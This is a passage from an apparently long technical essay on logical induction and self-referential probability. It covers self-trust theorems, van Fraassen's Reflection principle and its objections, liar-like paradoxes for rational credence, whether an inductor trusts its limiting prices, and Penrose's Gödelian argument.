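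Michael Caie argued in 2013 that rationality can require people to violate the laws of probability. In Campbell-Moore's account, Caie judges credences by how accurate they would be if you held them. Suppose your credence is x in π and y in ¬π, and we measure inaccuracy by the average squared error:

- If x is below 1/2, π is true, and the inaccuracy is ((1 − x)² + y²)/2, which is always more than 1/8.
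- If x is at least 1/2, π is false, and the inaccuracy is (x² + (1 − y)²)/2, which is exactly 1/8 when x = 1/2 and y = 1.

The best credences are therefore 1/2 in π and 1 in ¬π, although these add up to 3/2. If the two credences have to add up to 1, the inaccuracy is at least 1/4.

Campbell-Moore replies that Caie's standard has much worse consequences. It can require different credences in logically equivalent sentences, such as 1/2 in π and 0 in "π or 0 = 1". It sometimes requires credences below 0 too, if we allow them. Giving up the laws of probability doesn't preserve self-knowledge either. The standard recommends a credence of 1/2 in the sentence "my credence in this sentence is at most 1/2". The sentence is then true, but you are only 50% confident in it.

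Campbell-Moore agrees with Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein that credences should fit the world, and that we shouldn't count a credence as better because it changes the world to fit it. I find this a persuasive objection to Caie, but it doesn't tell us what credence to have in π. If your credence is 1/3, π is true, and the most accurate credence is 1. If you then adopt credence 1, π is false and the most accurate credence is 0, but adopting 0 makes π true again.

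Campbell-Moore's own proposal adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which builds up the set of true sentences in stages and leaves some sentences, such as the liar, without a truth value. In the probabilistic version, some sentences have only a range of probabilities, sometimes as wide as 0 to 1. Campbell-Moore restates the principle of self-knowledge using a truth predicate: if it is *true* that the probability of φ is at least r, then it is certain that the probability of φ is at least r. This avoids the contradiction because neither "the probability of π is at least 1/2" nor its negation counts as true. The semantics can also satisfy a version of the Gaifman condition. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, also avoids a precise credence, arguing that a rational person should suspend judgment about such sentences.

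A logical inductor gives π a definite price every day, and π is definitely true or false. With p = 1/2, the prices of π and ¬π on day n both approach 50 cents. The inductor couldn't keep using Caie's credences, because a trader could sell a share of each sentence for a total of $1.50 and owe only $1 when the bets were settled. It also accepts the equivalence that Egan and Elga wanted Alice to reject. It gives up exact self-knowledge, as Christiano and colleagues' assignment does. Unlike that assignment, it is a program we can run, but its self-knowledge is reliable only after some unknown number of days.

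## In what sense does a logical inductor trust its future beliefs?

By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory can prove "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ is true" only when it already proves φ. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues look for a similar principle that uses high probability instead of proof. Their principle is that a reasoner should now give φ a probability of about p or more, conditional on its later self giving φ a probability above p. A logical inductor satisfies a version of this principle, restricted to avoid problems with liar sentences.

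### Estimating a later price

A formula is a logically uncertain variable if Γ proves that exactly one number satisfies it, even if nobody knows which. An example is "1 if there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, and 0 otherwise". In general, the indicator of a sentence φ, written 1(φ), is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The inductor's estimate of 1(φ_n) on day n is the expected value E_n defined earlier, and it approaches that day's price of φ_n as n grows. The price of φ_n on a later day is also a logically uncertain variable, because Γ can prove that the inductor's program outputs exactly one such price.

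A deferral function f gives the later day, f(n), which must be greater than n. A program must also be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). For example, f(n) could be n + 1, 2n or 2ⁿ. The second condition ensures that an efficient program can determine, on day f(n), that it is the day to return to φ_n. This excludes, for example, a function that equals n + 1 or n + 2 depending on the result of a computation far too long to finish by then.

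Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deferral function f and every efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_n,

P_n(φ_n) − E_n(P_f(n)(φ_n)) → 0 as n → ∞.

For large n, a logical inductor's price for the sentence φ_n on day n is about the price it expects on a later day f(n). "Logical Induction" calls this property "no expected net update". Suppose the inductor considers prices of 90 cents and 30 cents equally likely on day f(n). It then expects a price of 60 cents, so for large n its price on day n must also be about 60 cents. If it already knows the later price, it adopts that price now. A more general theorem gives the same result for estimates of any efficiently computable sequence of logically uncertain variables between 0 and 1.

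Ordinary probability theory has a similar rule about evidence. If you know that tomorrow's evidence will convince you that Miss Scarlet was the murderer, you should already believe it today. A logical inductor can also change its beliefs just by computing for longer, and the theorem covers these changes too.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose φ_n costs 50 cents today but the inductor's estimate of its price on day f(n) is 60 cents. That estimate is an average of the prices of sentences such as "φ_n will cost more than 30 cents on day f(n)". A trader can therefore sell a bundle containing a small fraction of a share in each of these sentences for 60 cents, and buy a share of φ_n for 50 cents. On day f(n), the inductor's estimate of its own current price for φ_n is almost exact, so the bundle costs about as much as φ_n. The trader sells φ_n, buys back the bundle, and keeps about 10 cents.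 If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could repeat this forever. The argument doesn't require Γ to prove or disprove φ_n, so the theorem also covers undecidable sentences.

### A later self that is always wrong

An inductor's current belief can equal its expected later belief even if it doesn't trust its later self at all. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an inductor that expects its later self to have enough time to determine whether φ is true, and then to believe φ exactly when φ is false. Suppose the inductor gives φ a probability of 50% today. It then sees a 50% chance that φ is true and its later self will give φ a probability of 0, and a 50% chance that φ is false and its later self will give φ a probability of 1. The expected later probability is 50%, as "no expected net update" requires.

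This example works only if φ costs 50 cents today. If φ cost 70 cents, the expected later price would be 30 cents, and the averages wouldn't match. But the 50-cent case is enough to show that the theorem about averages doesn't establish trust. The theorem rules out a later self whose prices are predictably too high or too low overall, but it doesn't guarantee that high prices go with true sentences.

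The difference matters for decisions. Suppose the inductor can buy a ticket now for 50 cents that pays $1 if φ is true, or let its later self decide whether to buy it. In the example with later prices of 90 and 30 cents, buying now has an expected profit of 10 cents. If the later self is trustworthy, it will buy only when its price for φ is 90 cents. This happens half the time and gives an expected profit of 40 cents, so waiting has an expected profit of 20 cents overall. If the later self is always wrong, it will buy only when φ is false, and waiting has an expected loss of 25 cents.

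### The self-trust theorem

The self-trust theorem rules out the later self that is always wrong. It uses a weight w_n that depends on whether the later price of φ_n is above a threshold p_n. The weight is 0 if the later price is at most p_n, and 1 if it is at least p_n + δ_n, where δ_n is a small positive margin. In between, it rises in a straight line. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

E_n(1(φ_n) × w_n) ≥ p_n × E_n(w_n) − ε_n,

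where the error ε_n shrinks to zero as n grows. The sentences and margins must be efficiently computable, and the thresholds may also depend continuously on the inductor's prices so far.

We can read this as comparing two tickets. Let the threshold be 95 cents. Ticket A pays $1 if the later price of φ_n is clearly above 95 cents, and part of a dollar if it is only just above. Ticket B pays the same, but only if φ_n is also true. For large n, ticket B must be worth at least 95% as much as ticket A, apart from the small error. So if ticket A is worth 20 cents, ticket B is worth at least about 19. The inductor therefore now gives φ_n a probability of at least about 95% conditional on its later price being above 95 cents, even if it currently thinks φ_n is unlikely.

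The later self that is always wrong fails this test. Ticket A would be worth 50 cents, because there is a 50% chance that the later price will be $1. But ticket B would be worth nothing, because φ is false whenever the later price is high.

The proof uses a conditional version of "no expected net update". Let X_n be a logically uncertain variable and let w be any weight between 0 and 1 that a trader could calculate continuously from the prices up to day f(n). Then the difference between

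E_n(X_n × w) and E_n(E_f(n)(X_n) × w)

converges to zero. The reason is that on day f(n) the weight is just a known number. The inductor's estimates of X_n and of its own estimate of X_n agree on that day, and they still agree after we multiply both by the same number. If they were going to agree on day f(n) but differed on day n, a trader could profit from the gap as before.

Self-trust follows in three steps:

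1. Let X_n be the indicator of φ_n, and let w be the weight w_n from the theorem. Today's estimate of 1(φ_n) × w_n is then close to today's estimate of the *later estimate* of 1(φ_n), multiplied by w_n.
2. The later estimate of 1(φ_n) is close to the later price of φ_n, so we can replace one with the other.
3. Whenever w_n is above zero, the later price is above p_n. So the later price multiplied by w_n is never less than p_n × w_n, and the inductor's estimates respect this inequality, apart from a vanishing error.

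If we use a weight that picks out low prices instead, the same steps show that φ_n has probability at most about p_n when the later price will be below p_n.

The error term limits what we can conclude about unlikely suppositions. Suppose ticket A is worth a tenth of a cent because the inductor thinks the later price will almost certainly stay below 95 cents. If ε_n is half a cent, the theorem allows ticket B to be worth nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees little self-trust if the supposition becomes less and less likely as n grows.

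A logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs also doesn't show that those beliefs deserve trust. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, a predictor is calibrated exactly when a kind of deference principle holds between the actual frequencies and its predictions. But this doesn't make anyone who hears the predictions trust them. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors applies to both decidable and undecidable sentences, while the calibration theorems apply only to decidable ones. For example, if φ_n is Con(PA) on every day n, the self-trust theorem holds whether the inductor's price for Con(PA) converges to 99% or to 1%.

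### "My later price for this sentence is below 50 cents"

The weight has to rise gradually because of sentences λ_n for which Γ proves

λ_n ↔ P_f(n)(λ_n) < 0.5.

These are liar sentences about a later day. By paradox resistance, the later price of λ_n will be extremely close to 50 cents, so the price today is also about 50 cents. Here is what the inductor should believe about λ_n on three different suppositions:

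| Supposition about the later price | Probability of λ_n now |
|---|---|
| At least 50 cents | About 0 |
| Below 50 cents | About 100% |
| Between 49 and 51 cents | About 50% |

The first row would break a version of self-trust with a sharp threshold. The later price has about a 50% chance of being at least 50 cents, so the sharp version would require "λ_n is true and its later price is at least 50 cents" to have a probability of at least about 25%. But Γ refutes that combination, so the combination's price converges to zero.

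A gradual weight removes the problem. Suppose the threshold is 50 cents, the margin δ_n is 1 cent, and the later price is 50.0001 cents. The weight is then 0.0001, so ticket A pays a hundredth of a cent. Both tickets are worth almost nothing, and the theorem holds. A smaller margin doesn't bring the problem back, because for any efficiently computable sequence of margins, traders can force the later price so close to 50 cents that its distance from 50 becomes a negligible fraction of the margin.

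If the threshold is 49 cents instead, the weight is 1 whichever side of 50 cents the later price falls on. Supposing that the price will be above 49 cents then gives no information about λ_n, so its probability stays at about 50%, as the theorem requires.

A sharp version would be undesirable even if it were possible, because someone who knows the exact later price of λ_n knows whether λ_n is true, and should ignore the later self's opinion. An inductor given its later self's exact prices can therefore expect to do better than that self on liar sentences, but it defers when it has only approximate information about those prices.

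### Van Fraassen's Reflection principle

Philosophers have debated a similar principle since 1984, when Bas van Fraassen proposed Reflection. Under Reflection, your current credence in A, on the supposition that your later credence in A will be r, should be r. Your current credence should therefore equal the average of your possible later credences, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book argument, which *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sets out in detail. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that your credence in A will be 90% tomorrow, but your current credence in A, conditional on that, is only 60%. A bookie buys from you, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, on the condition that the sale is cancelled if your credence tomorrow isn't 90%. If your credence is 90%, the bookie sells the ticket back to you for 90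 cents and makes 30 cents. The bookie also bets you 15 cents at even odds that your credence won't be 90%, and so makes 15 cents overall in either case.

The traders in the proof of the self-trust theorem use essentially this strategy, except that their orders must change continuously with the prices. So they can't bet on the exact supposition that Reflection uses, "my later credence will be r".

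Most objections to Reflection describe people who expect something to go wrong with their beliefs. In an example by David Christensen, you know you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection tells you to be 99% confident now that you can fly this way. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would disturb his judgment.

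A logical inductor has no equivalent of the drug. "The price of φ on day f(n)" refers to the output of a particular program, not to whatever appears on the screen of a computer that someone has tampered with. If we changed the program's prices on finitely many days, the result would still be a logical inductor. But if we changed them on every day that is a power of 2, pricing obvious falsehoods such as "1 + 1 = n + 2" at 99 cents, the altered market wouldn't satisfy the logical induction criterion, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. The original inductor would price those falsehoods near zero, however high their prices were in the altered market.

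Other objections involve forgetting. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this meal. You will remember only that you eat spaghetti at 10% of your dinners, so Reflection requires you to be 10% confident that you are eating it now. In Frank Arntzenius's example, you are walking to Shangri-La by the mountain path. Had you gone by sea, monks would have replaced your memories with false ones of the mountains, so when you arrive you will be only 50% confident that you came through the mountains.

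Monton (2002) discusses a related case, the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty knows on Sunday that she will wake on Monday, and that a drug will then make her forget waking. If a fair coin lands tails, she will wake again on Tuesday. Adam Elga argued that when she wakes on Monday, without knowing the day, her credence in heads should be 1/3. She could therefore predict on Sunday that her credence would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, which violates Reflection.

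None of this can happen to a logical inductor, because its deductive process never withdraws a theorem, traders can use the prices from every earlier day, and the program always has the number of the current day. A machine that deleted old theorems to save space would be a different kind of reasoner. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) keeps Reflection for learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable ones.

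One objection to Reflection does apply to logical inductors. In an example adapted from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, for good reasons. Reflection requires the scientist to lower their confidence now. The objection is that expecting evidence against a hypothesis is different from having it.

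A logical inductor has to follow Reflection here. If a conjecture cost 90 cents and the inductor expected it to cost 10 cents later, a trader could profit from the difference. Briggs agrees that the scientist should follow Reflection, provided the scientist expects the later evidence to be true and not misleading. This seems right, because the record of other small-town scientists is already evidence about the hypothesis. The scientist can take that record into account before learning the particular reasons for doubt.

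### Correcting for expected mistakes

Briggs argues that Reflection holds if you are certain that you will update your credences by Bayes' rule and that the evidence you update on will be true. Otherwise, you should correct for the mistakes you expect. If you expect a later credence of r to be too high by D, then your current credence, supposing that the later one will be r, should be r − D.

In Patrick Maher's example, a magician named Persi will persuade you that he knows how a fair coin landed. You are now 90% confident that he will know, and you think he will otherwise be guessing. Your present credence in heads, given that he reports heads, is therefore 90% plus half of the remaining 10%, or 95%. But you will be 100% confident once he reports it, so D is 5 percentage points. With Christensen's drug, D can be so large that learning you will be 99% confident you can fly leaves your present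 credence unchanged.

A logical inductor can't expect this sort of mistake in itself. By the conditional version of "no expected net update", the error it expects in its later prices approaches zero even if we count only cases where the later price is high, or only cases where it is low, as long as the cutoff is gradual. The inductor may still make large mistakes later, but it can't tell in advance which way to correct them. This holds even though its methods change as some traders gain money and others lose it.

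Briggs's argument doesn't establish this for logical inductors. It assumes that the reasoner obeys the laws of probability, knows its present credences perfectly, and will receive one of a fixed set of mutually exclusive pieces of evidence. A logical inductor can fail to meet the first two conditions on any particular day, and it doesn't revise its prices by applying Bayes' rule to new theorems. It trusts its future beliefs because no efficient trader can exploit it.

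Briggs thinks that being vulnerable to van Fraassen's Dutch book shows only "self-doubt", which may be perfectly reasonable if you expect to take the drug. The Dutch book is therefore a weak argument that people should satisfy Reflection. But resistance to efficient betting strategies is part of the definition of a logical inductor, and self-trust follows from it.

The philosophical debate has also moved towards less idealised reasoners. Van Fraassen's *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023) comments on work by Michael Rescorla that weakens the notion of a sure loss and the assumption that people know their own credences. Logical induction also weakens both.

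### Deferring to someone who is unsure of themselves

Reflection also works poorly for experts who don't know exactly what their own opinions are. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts "modest". Suppose there are two possibilities, a and b. If a is true, the expert is 70% confident in a, and if b is true, the expert is 40% confident in a. The expert knows this but doesn't know which possibility is true, and so isn't sure of their own credence. If you learn that the expert's credence in a is 70%, you can infer that a is true, so your credence in a should be 100%, not the 70% that Reflection requires.

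A logical inductor is also modest, because its beliefs about its own prices are only approximate. New Reflection, a popular repair, says to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning what their own opinions were. In the example, this gives the right answer, 100%. But Dorst and colleagues show that New Reflection lets you "defer" to someone who is reliably wrong. Suppose the expert gives 80% credence to whichever of two possibilities is false, and you are 50% confident in each. An expert who learned their own credences could work out which possibility was true, so you satisfy New Reflection. This expert is a milder version of the inductor's always-wrong later self, and passes the same test of averages, because the expert's average credence in each possibility is 50%, the same as yours.

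Dorst and colleagues propose that you count as deferring to an expert if you would rather make any decision using the expert's opinions than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a principle called Total Trust. As stated in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023), the principle requires that, for any quantity X and any number t, your estimate of X is above t if you suppose that the expert's estimate is above t. Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

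The self-trust theorem has almost the same form, with the later self as the expert, a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one, and an error that shrinks to zero over time. Dorst and colleagues proved their equivalence for coherent credences over a finite set of possibilities, so it doesn't automatically apply to logical inductors. But the conditional version of "no expected net update" gives a similar result for simple decisions.

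Suppose the inductor leaves the decision about the 50-cent ticket on φ_n to its later self, which buys a whole ticket if the price of φ_n is then clearly above 50 cents, none if it is 50 cents or less, and a fraction of a ticket in between. The inductor's expected profit from waiting is close to its estimate of the later price minus 50 cents, counting only the cases in which the later self buys. This can't be negative, so waiting is at least as good as refusing the ticket now. Waiting is also at least about as good as buying now, because it avoids the cases in which the later price is below 50 cents. So, apart from a vanishing error, the inductor never expects to lose by leaving the decision to its later self, if waiting costs nothing.

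### Liar sentences and rational credence

Some philosophers apply Reflection to ideally rational credences instead of later ones. Under this principle, called Rational Reflection, it is rational to have credence r in A on the supposition that r is the rational credence in A. Elga objected that learning what the rational credence was gives you new information, which may make a different credence rational.

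Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a contradiction from a much weaker principle that avoids Elga's objection. Writing Cr(A) for the rational credence in A, the principle is

Cr(A and "Cr(A) = 0") = 0.

It would be strange to give any credence to "it's raining, and the rational credence that it's raining is zero". But now let L be a sentence equivalent to "Cr(L) = 0":

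1. By the principle, the rational credence in "L and Cr(L) = 0" is 0.
2. Since L is equivalent to "Cr(L) = 0", that conjunction is equivalent to L. So the rational credence in L is 0.
3. This is exactly what L claims, so we have proved L.
4. A sentence we have proved should have a rational credence above 0, which contradicts step 2.

The argument assumes very little logic, so standard ways of avoiding the liar paradox, such as rejecting proof by contradiction, don't block it. Schechter considers several responses, including denying that L has a rational credence and dividing rational credence into a hierarchy of levels, but finds that they have drawbacks. Schechter thinks rejecting the weak principle may be the best option, though it seems to mean giving up rational reflection principles altogether.

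The self-trust theorem isn't about ideally rational credence, so this paradox doesn't threaten it directly. But we can construct a similar sequence of sentences for a logical inductor, in which L_n is equivalent to "the price of L_n on day n is exactly 0". The price of L_n on day n converges to 0 because, as with the earlier liar sentences, a trader could profit by selling L_n if that price kept rising above some fixed positive amount.

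But the price can't be exactly 0 on infinitely many days. On day n, a trader could buy a whole share of L_n if it is free, a fraction of a share if it costs less than 2^(−n) dollars, and nothing otherwise. The trader would lose less than $1 in total on the days when L_n is false, and gain $1 on each day the price is exactly 0. So from some day onwards, the price of L_n is positive and L_n is false.

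The inductor therefore gives each of these false sentences a tiny positive probability, and no contradiction follows. This violates Schechter's principle, which requires a probability of exactly 0 for "L_n and the price of L_n is 0", a sentence equivalent to L_n. But the violation shrinks towards zero as n grows. Rational credence could avoid the contradiction in the same way. If the rational credence in L were one in a million, L would be false, and the argument would never reach step 3. So we can give up the exact principle and still keep an approximate version of rational reflection.

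## Does a logical inductor believe that its own method works?

The self-trust theorem shows that a logical inductor roughly defers to its prices on a later day f(n), as long as a program can compute f(n). In 2017, Garrabrant and colleagues described logical inductors as trusting "their own reasoning process as a whole", but each application of the theorem concerns particular later days. Someone who trusts a method as a whole also expects it to settle on answers and expects those answers to be right.

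Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether any logical inductor over PA can have this kind of trust. The question sets two conditions for every sentence φ:

1. PA proves that the limiting price P∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1.
2. The difference between E_n(P∞(φ)), the inductor's estimate of the limiting price on day n, and the current price P_n(φ) converges to zero.

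The second condition resembles the "no expected net update" theorem but doesn't follow from it, because the limiting price isn't the price on any particular day. No program can compute the limiting prices, because they give probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic, and as *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* points out, no computable probability function does that.

The first condition matters because the inductor's estimates make sense only for quantities that PA can prove to have exactly one value. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices converge assuming the theory is consistent, so inside PA their proof shows only that the prices converge *if PA is consistent*.

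### An extra line that never runs

Garrabrant gives an example that meets the first condition but not the second. His example adds a line to the usual algorithm that sets all prices to 0 forever if the deductive process ever produces a contradiction. Since PA is consistent, this line never runs, but it lets PA prove that every price converges. This is because the original proof applies if PA is consistent, and every limiting price is 0 if PA is inconsistent.

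The price of a trivial truth such as "1 = 1" converges to $1. PA proves that this limiting price is $1 if PA is consistent and $0 otherwise, so the inductor's estimate of it converges to the limiting price of Con(PA), which might be 60 cents or 1 cent. An inductor can be almost certain that 1 = 1 and yet, because it doubts that PA is consistent, expect its price for "1 = 1" to end up at 60 cents on average.

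Setting the prices to some other value doesn't help. If the limiting price of Con(PA) is 60 cents, the estimates converge to these values:

| Price of every sentence if PA is inconsistent | Estimated limiting price of "1 = 1" | Estimated limiting price of "0 = 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60¢ | 0 |
| 50¢ | 80¢ | 20¢ |
| $1 | $1 | 40¢ |

The second condition requires $1 for "1 = 1" and $0 for "0 = 1", and no single value satisfies both. All three programs output the same prices, because the extra line never runs. The estimates differ only because PA can't prove that the line never runs.

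### The attempted answer

A commenter on Garrabrant's post first tried freezing all prices on the day a contradiction appears. If PA were inconsistent, the limiting price would then be the price on some later day, and logical inductors defer to their later prices. But the self-trust theorem applies only to later days that a program can calculate. For every computable function f, the inductor learns to expect no contradiction by day f(n), so it can't treat the day of the contradiction as day f(n).

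The commenter then proposed a different rule. If the deductive process produces a contradiction, it discards that day's output and returns to the last consistent set of sentences. From then on, it keeps adding the first sentence in alphabetical order that is consistent with the set, where "consistent" means only that a truth table reveals no contradiction. Garrabrant had suggested starting with a similar deductive process, which adds a sentence only if it is consistent with all the previous ones. PA can then prove that the algorithm is a logical inductor over some consistent set of sentences, but not that this set matches PA.

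This solves the problem with "1 = 1". Once the deductive process has produced "1 = 1" without a contradiction, the sentence stays in the set whatever happens later, so PA can prove that its limiting price is $1. The same is true of every other theorem of PA.

Undecidable sentences are harder. If PA were inconsistent, the new rule would eventually settle every sentence as true or false, so each limiting price would be $1 or $0, depending partly on alphabetical order. There is no obvious reason for the inductor's estimate of a sentence's limiting price to match the sentence's current price.

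The commenter tried to prove that a logical inductor believes its own method works by showing that it becomes confident that its current price is close to the limit. The commenter claimed that, for any margin ε, PA can prove "the price of φ on day n is within ε of its limit" for all but finitely many days n. Provability induction would then make the inductor confident of these statements. But the commenter later marked this step as false, and added that a modified proof for PA plus ¬Con(PA) suggested the construction was broken.

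The commenter doesn't explain why this step fails. PA proves that there is *some* day after which the price stays within ε of its limit, but it doesn't follow that PA can prove this about any particular day. Suppose that, for every sentence φ, PA could prove of some particular day that φ's price that day is within 25 cents of its limit. Then a program could search for such a proof and answer "yes" if the price on that day is above 50 cents, and "no" otherwise. PA proves that its theorems have a limiting price of $1 and that the sentences it refutes have a limiting price of $0, so the program would answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every sentence that PA refutes.

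But no program can do this. Let S be a sentence that amounts to "the program answers 'no' to S". If the program answers "no", PA can prove S by running the program, so the answer should have been "yes". If it answers "yes", PA can refute S in the same way, so the answer should have been "no".

This doesn't settle Garrabrant's question, because an inductor might become confident that its prices are near their limits even if PA doesn't prove it. The question still seems open. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) presents logical induction as a way for a program to judge whether another program will cooperate before it has a proof. The open problem it poses for logicians is a different one, about how long a proof that uses Löb's theorem has to be.

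*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* gives a positive result for a related problem. It describes a coherent assignment of probabilities that satisfies the 2013 reflection principle for its own definition. No program computes this assignment directly, but a program can produce guesses that converge to it. This answers the objection that the 2013 draft left the function Pr unspecified. But the construction works by preventing the underlying theory from proving much about the assignment, whereas Garrabrant wants PA to prove that the limit exists. The assignment also doesn't change over time, so it isn't a logical inductor.

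### Supposing that PA is consistent

In a second comment, the same commenter argued that doubts about consistency don't affect what a logical inductor expects of its prices on any day that a program can calculate. For any deferral function f,

E_n(P_f(n)(φ), given Con(PA)) − P_n(φ) → 0 as n → ∞.

Suppose φ has a limiting price of 30 cents. For large n, the inductor expects φ to cost about 30 cents on day 2ⁿ if PA is consistent. It expects about the same price if PA is inconsistent, because the average of the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each case, must be about 30 cents. With Garrabrant's extra line, by contrast, the estimated *limiting* price of "1 = 1" is $1 if PA is consistent and $0 if it isn't.

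The commenter's proof compares the prices on days n and f(n) with the limiting price. If PA is consistent, both prices converge to the same limit, so the inductor should expect them to be close to it. Its estimate of its current price is also almost exact, and supposing that PA is consistent barely changes that estimate. But the first part has the same gap as the withdrawn step, because a price that converges may still be far from its limit on a particular day.

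We can avoid the gap by leaving the limit out of the sentences the inductor considers. If φ has a limiting price of 30 cents, then "the price of φ on day 2ⁿ is between 29 and 31 cents" is true for all large enough n. PA can prove each of these true sentences because the inductor's prices are computable, so by provability induction the sentences' own prices on day n converge to $1. Since the limiting price of Con(PA) is positive, their prices conditional on Con(PA) also converge to $1. The same argument works for any margin and for any deferral function in place of 2ⁿ. The commenter's conclusion is therefore correct, at least for a fixed sentence φ.

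### Can PA prove that the algorithm meets the criterion?

A logical inductor might also believe that its method works in the sense that no efficient trader can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues' proof that their algorithm satisfies the logical induction criterion doesn't require the deductive process to be consistent. They don't discuss inconsistent processes, but their definition of exploitation implies that every market satisfies the criterion if the process is inconsistent, because no plausible worlds remain once a contradiction appears.

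For example, if the contradiction appears on day 1,000, only the first 999 days count towards a trader's net worth. A trader makes finitely many trades of limited size in that time, so its profits are limited whatever the prices are. Even a market that priced "1 = 1" at zero forever would therefore satisfy the criterion.

This means that PA should be able to prove that the algorithm satisfies the criterion without first proving that PA is consistent:

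- If the deductive process never produces a contradiction, the original proof applies.
- If it does produce one, no trader can exploit any market.

The algorithm does need a small repair. Budgeter decides how much to shrink a trader's orders by finding the plausible world in which the trader would do worst. If there are no plausible worlds, this step is undefined, and the algorithm may not output any prices. Garrabrant's extra line sets all prices to 0 in that case. The argument also assumes, as Garrabrant and the commenter both do, that PA can carry out the original proof. Brouwer's theorem is about real numbers, but MarketMaker needs only fractions close enough to a fixed point, and PA can prove that these exist.

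A logical inductor over PA with this extra line therefore becomes certain in the limit that its own algorithm satisfies the logical induction criterion. But the criterion implies convergence to coherent probabilities only if PA is consistent. If the limiting price of Con(PA) is 60 cents, the inductor approaches certainty that no efficient trader can exploit it, but gives only about a 60% probability to "my limiting price for '1 = 1' is $1".

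### Why the limiting prices are not a logical inductor

If we used a logical inductor's limiting prices every day, we wouldn't have a market, because markets have to be computable and the limiting prices aren't. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that even if we drop this requirement, an efficient trader can exploit any prices that never change.

The proof uses a tree of undecidable sentences. Let R be undecidable in PA. Then PA plus R and PA plus ¬R are both consistent, so each has an undecidable sentence that can split it again. After m rounds of splitting, there are 2ᵐ combinations, each consistent with PA, and exactly one of them is true in any plausible world. The post's tree consists of claims that stronger and stronger theories are consistent. A commenter pointed out that some of those combinations are impossible, because a stronger theory can be consistent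 only if the weaker ones are, and suggested using self-referential sentences instead.

The trader goes through the tree one combination at a time. Each day, it sells what it bought the day before and buys $1 worth of the next combination. Since prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, and it never risks more than $1. After ten splits there are 1,024 combinations, whose prices must add up to $1, so at least one costs 1/1,024 of a dollar or less. When the trader reaches it, $1 buys at least 1,024 shares, which are worth at least $1,024 in a world where that combination is true. The possible profit grows without limit as the trader moves further down the tree.

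In a real logical inductor, prices keep moving, so the trader may have to sell for less than it paid, and these losses can grow without bound. The post concludes that the criterion seems to restrict how traders behave while prices converge, and that it may be too strict. So trusting the limiting prices can't mean believing that they would satisfy the criterion.

The post suggests two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. The first would require unlimited profits in a set of worlds with positive probability. The second would require the trader's net worth to eventually exceed any given amount and stay above it. This trader would fail the second requirement because its net worth is usually −$1, with occasional spikes.

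The comment argues that the second change isn't enough. A trader could look for sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … such that a share of "φ₁ and … and φ_n" costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, and spend 2⁻ⁿ dollars on each combination. The trader spends at most $1 in total but gets at least one share of every combination, so its profit is unlimited if all the sentences are true. By uniform non-dogmatism, no program could list such a sequence for the limiting prices without access to the prices. The trader can find one because it sees the prices, which no program can compute.

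The first change also isn't enough if we choose a branch of the tree by tossing a fair coin at each split. At most 100 branches can keep every price above 1 cent, at most 1,000 can keep every price above a tenth of a cent, and so on. So with probability 1, we choose a branch where the prices fall to zero. The original trader's possible profits are unlimited on any such branch, because it visits every combination.

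With both changes, the limiting prices would pass if we also used them as the probabilities of the worlds. Every trade would then have an expected profit of zero. If a trader with limited losses had even a 1% chance of its net worth tending to infinity, its expected net worth would eventually be positive, which is impossible when every trade has zero expected profit.

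## Why does belief in one's own consistency not lead a logical inductor into contradiction?

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent theory cannot prove that all its own theorems are true, and the theorem's proof works for any predicate that obeys the same three rules as provability. If belief obeys those rules, a reasoner who believes in its own consistency contradicts itself. Philosophers have discussed such paradoxes since at least the 1960s. In 1995, Chalmers used one to criticise Penrose's second argument, which avoids the main objection to his first.

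### Penrose's second argument

The second argument, also from *Shadows of the Mind*, supposes that a formal system F proves exactly what human mathematicians can in principle prove. Penrose abbreviates this supposition to "I am F". In his 1996 restatement, a mathematician who is shown F reasons roughly as follows:

1. If I am F, then F is sound, because my methods of proof are sound.
2. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". If I am F, the axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
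3. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ doesn't prove it.
4. I have just established "if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true". If I am F, then F can prove this conditional too.
5. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so it proves its own Gödel sentence. This contradicts step 3, so I am not F.

Chalmers states the argument with the stronger supposition "I *know* that I am F". In this form, the argument shows only that nobody can know which formal system they are, though even this would rule out discovering which system they are by studying the brain. Penrose replies that he needs only the supposition "I am F", and concludes that we can't be any system F that someone could show us.

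Chalmers thinks this argument is much better than the first, because nobody has to work out whether F is sound by examining it. But step 1 still relies on the mathematician knowing "I am sound", and Chalmers argues that this assumption causes the contradiction.

### A contradiction that needs no machine

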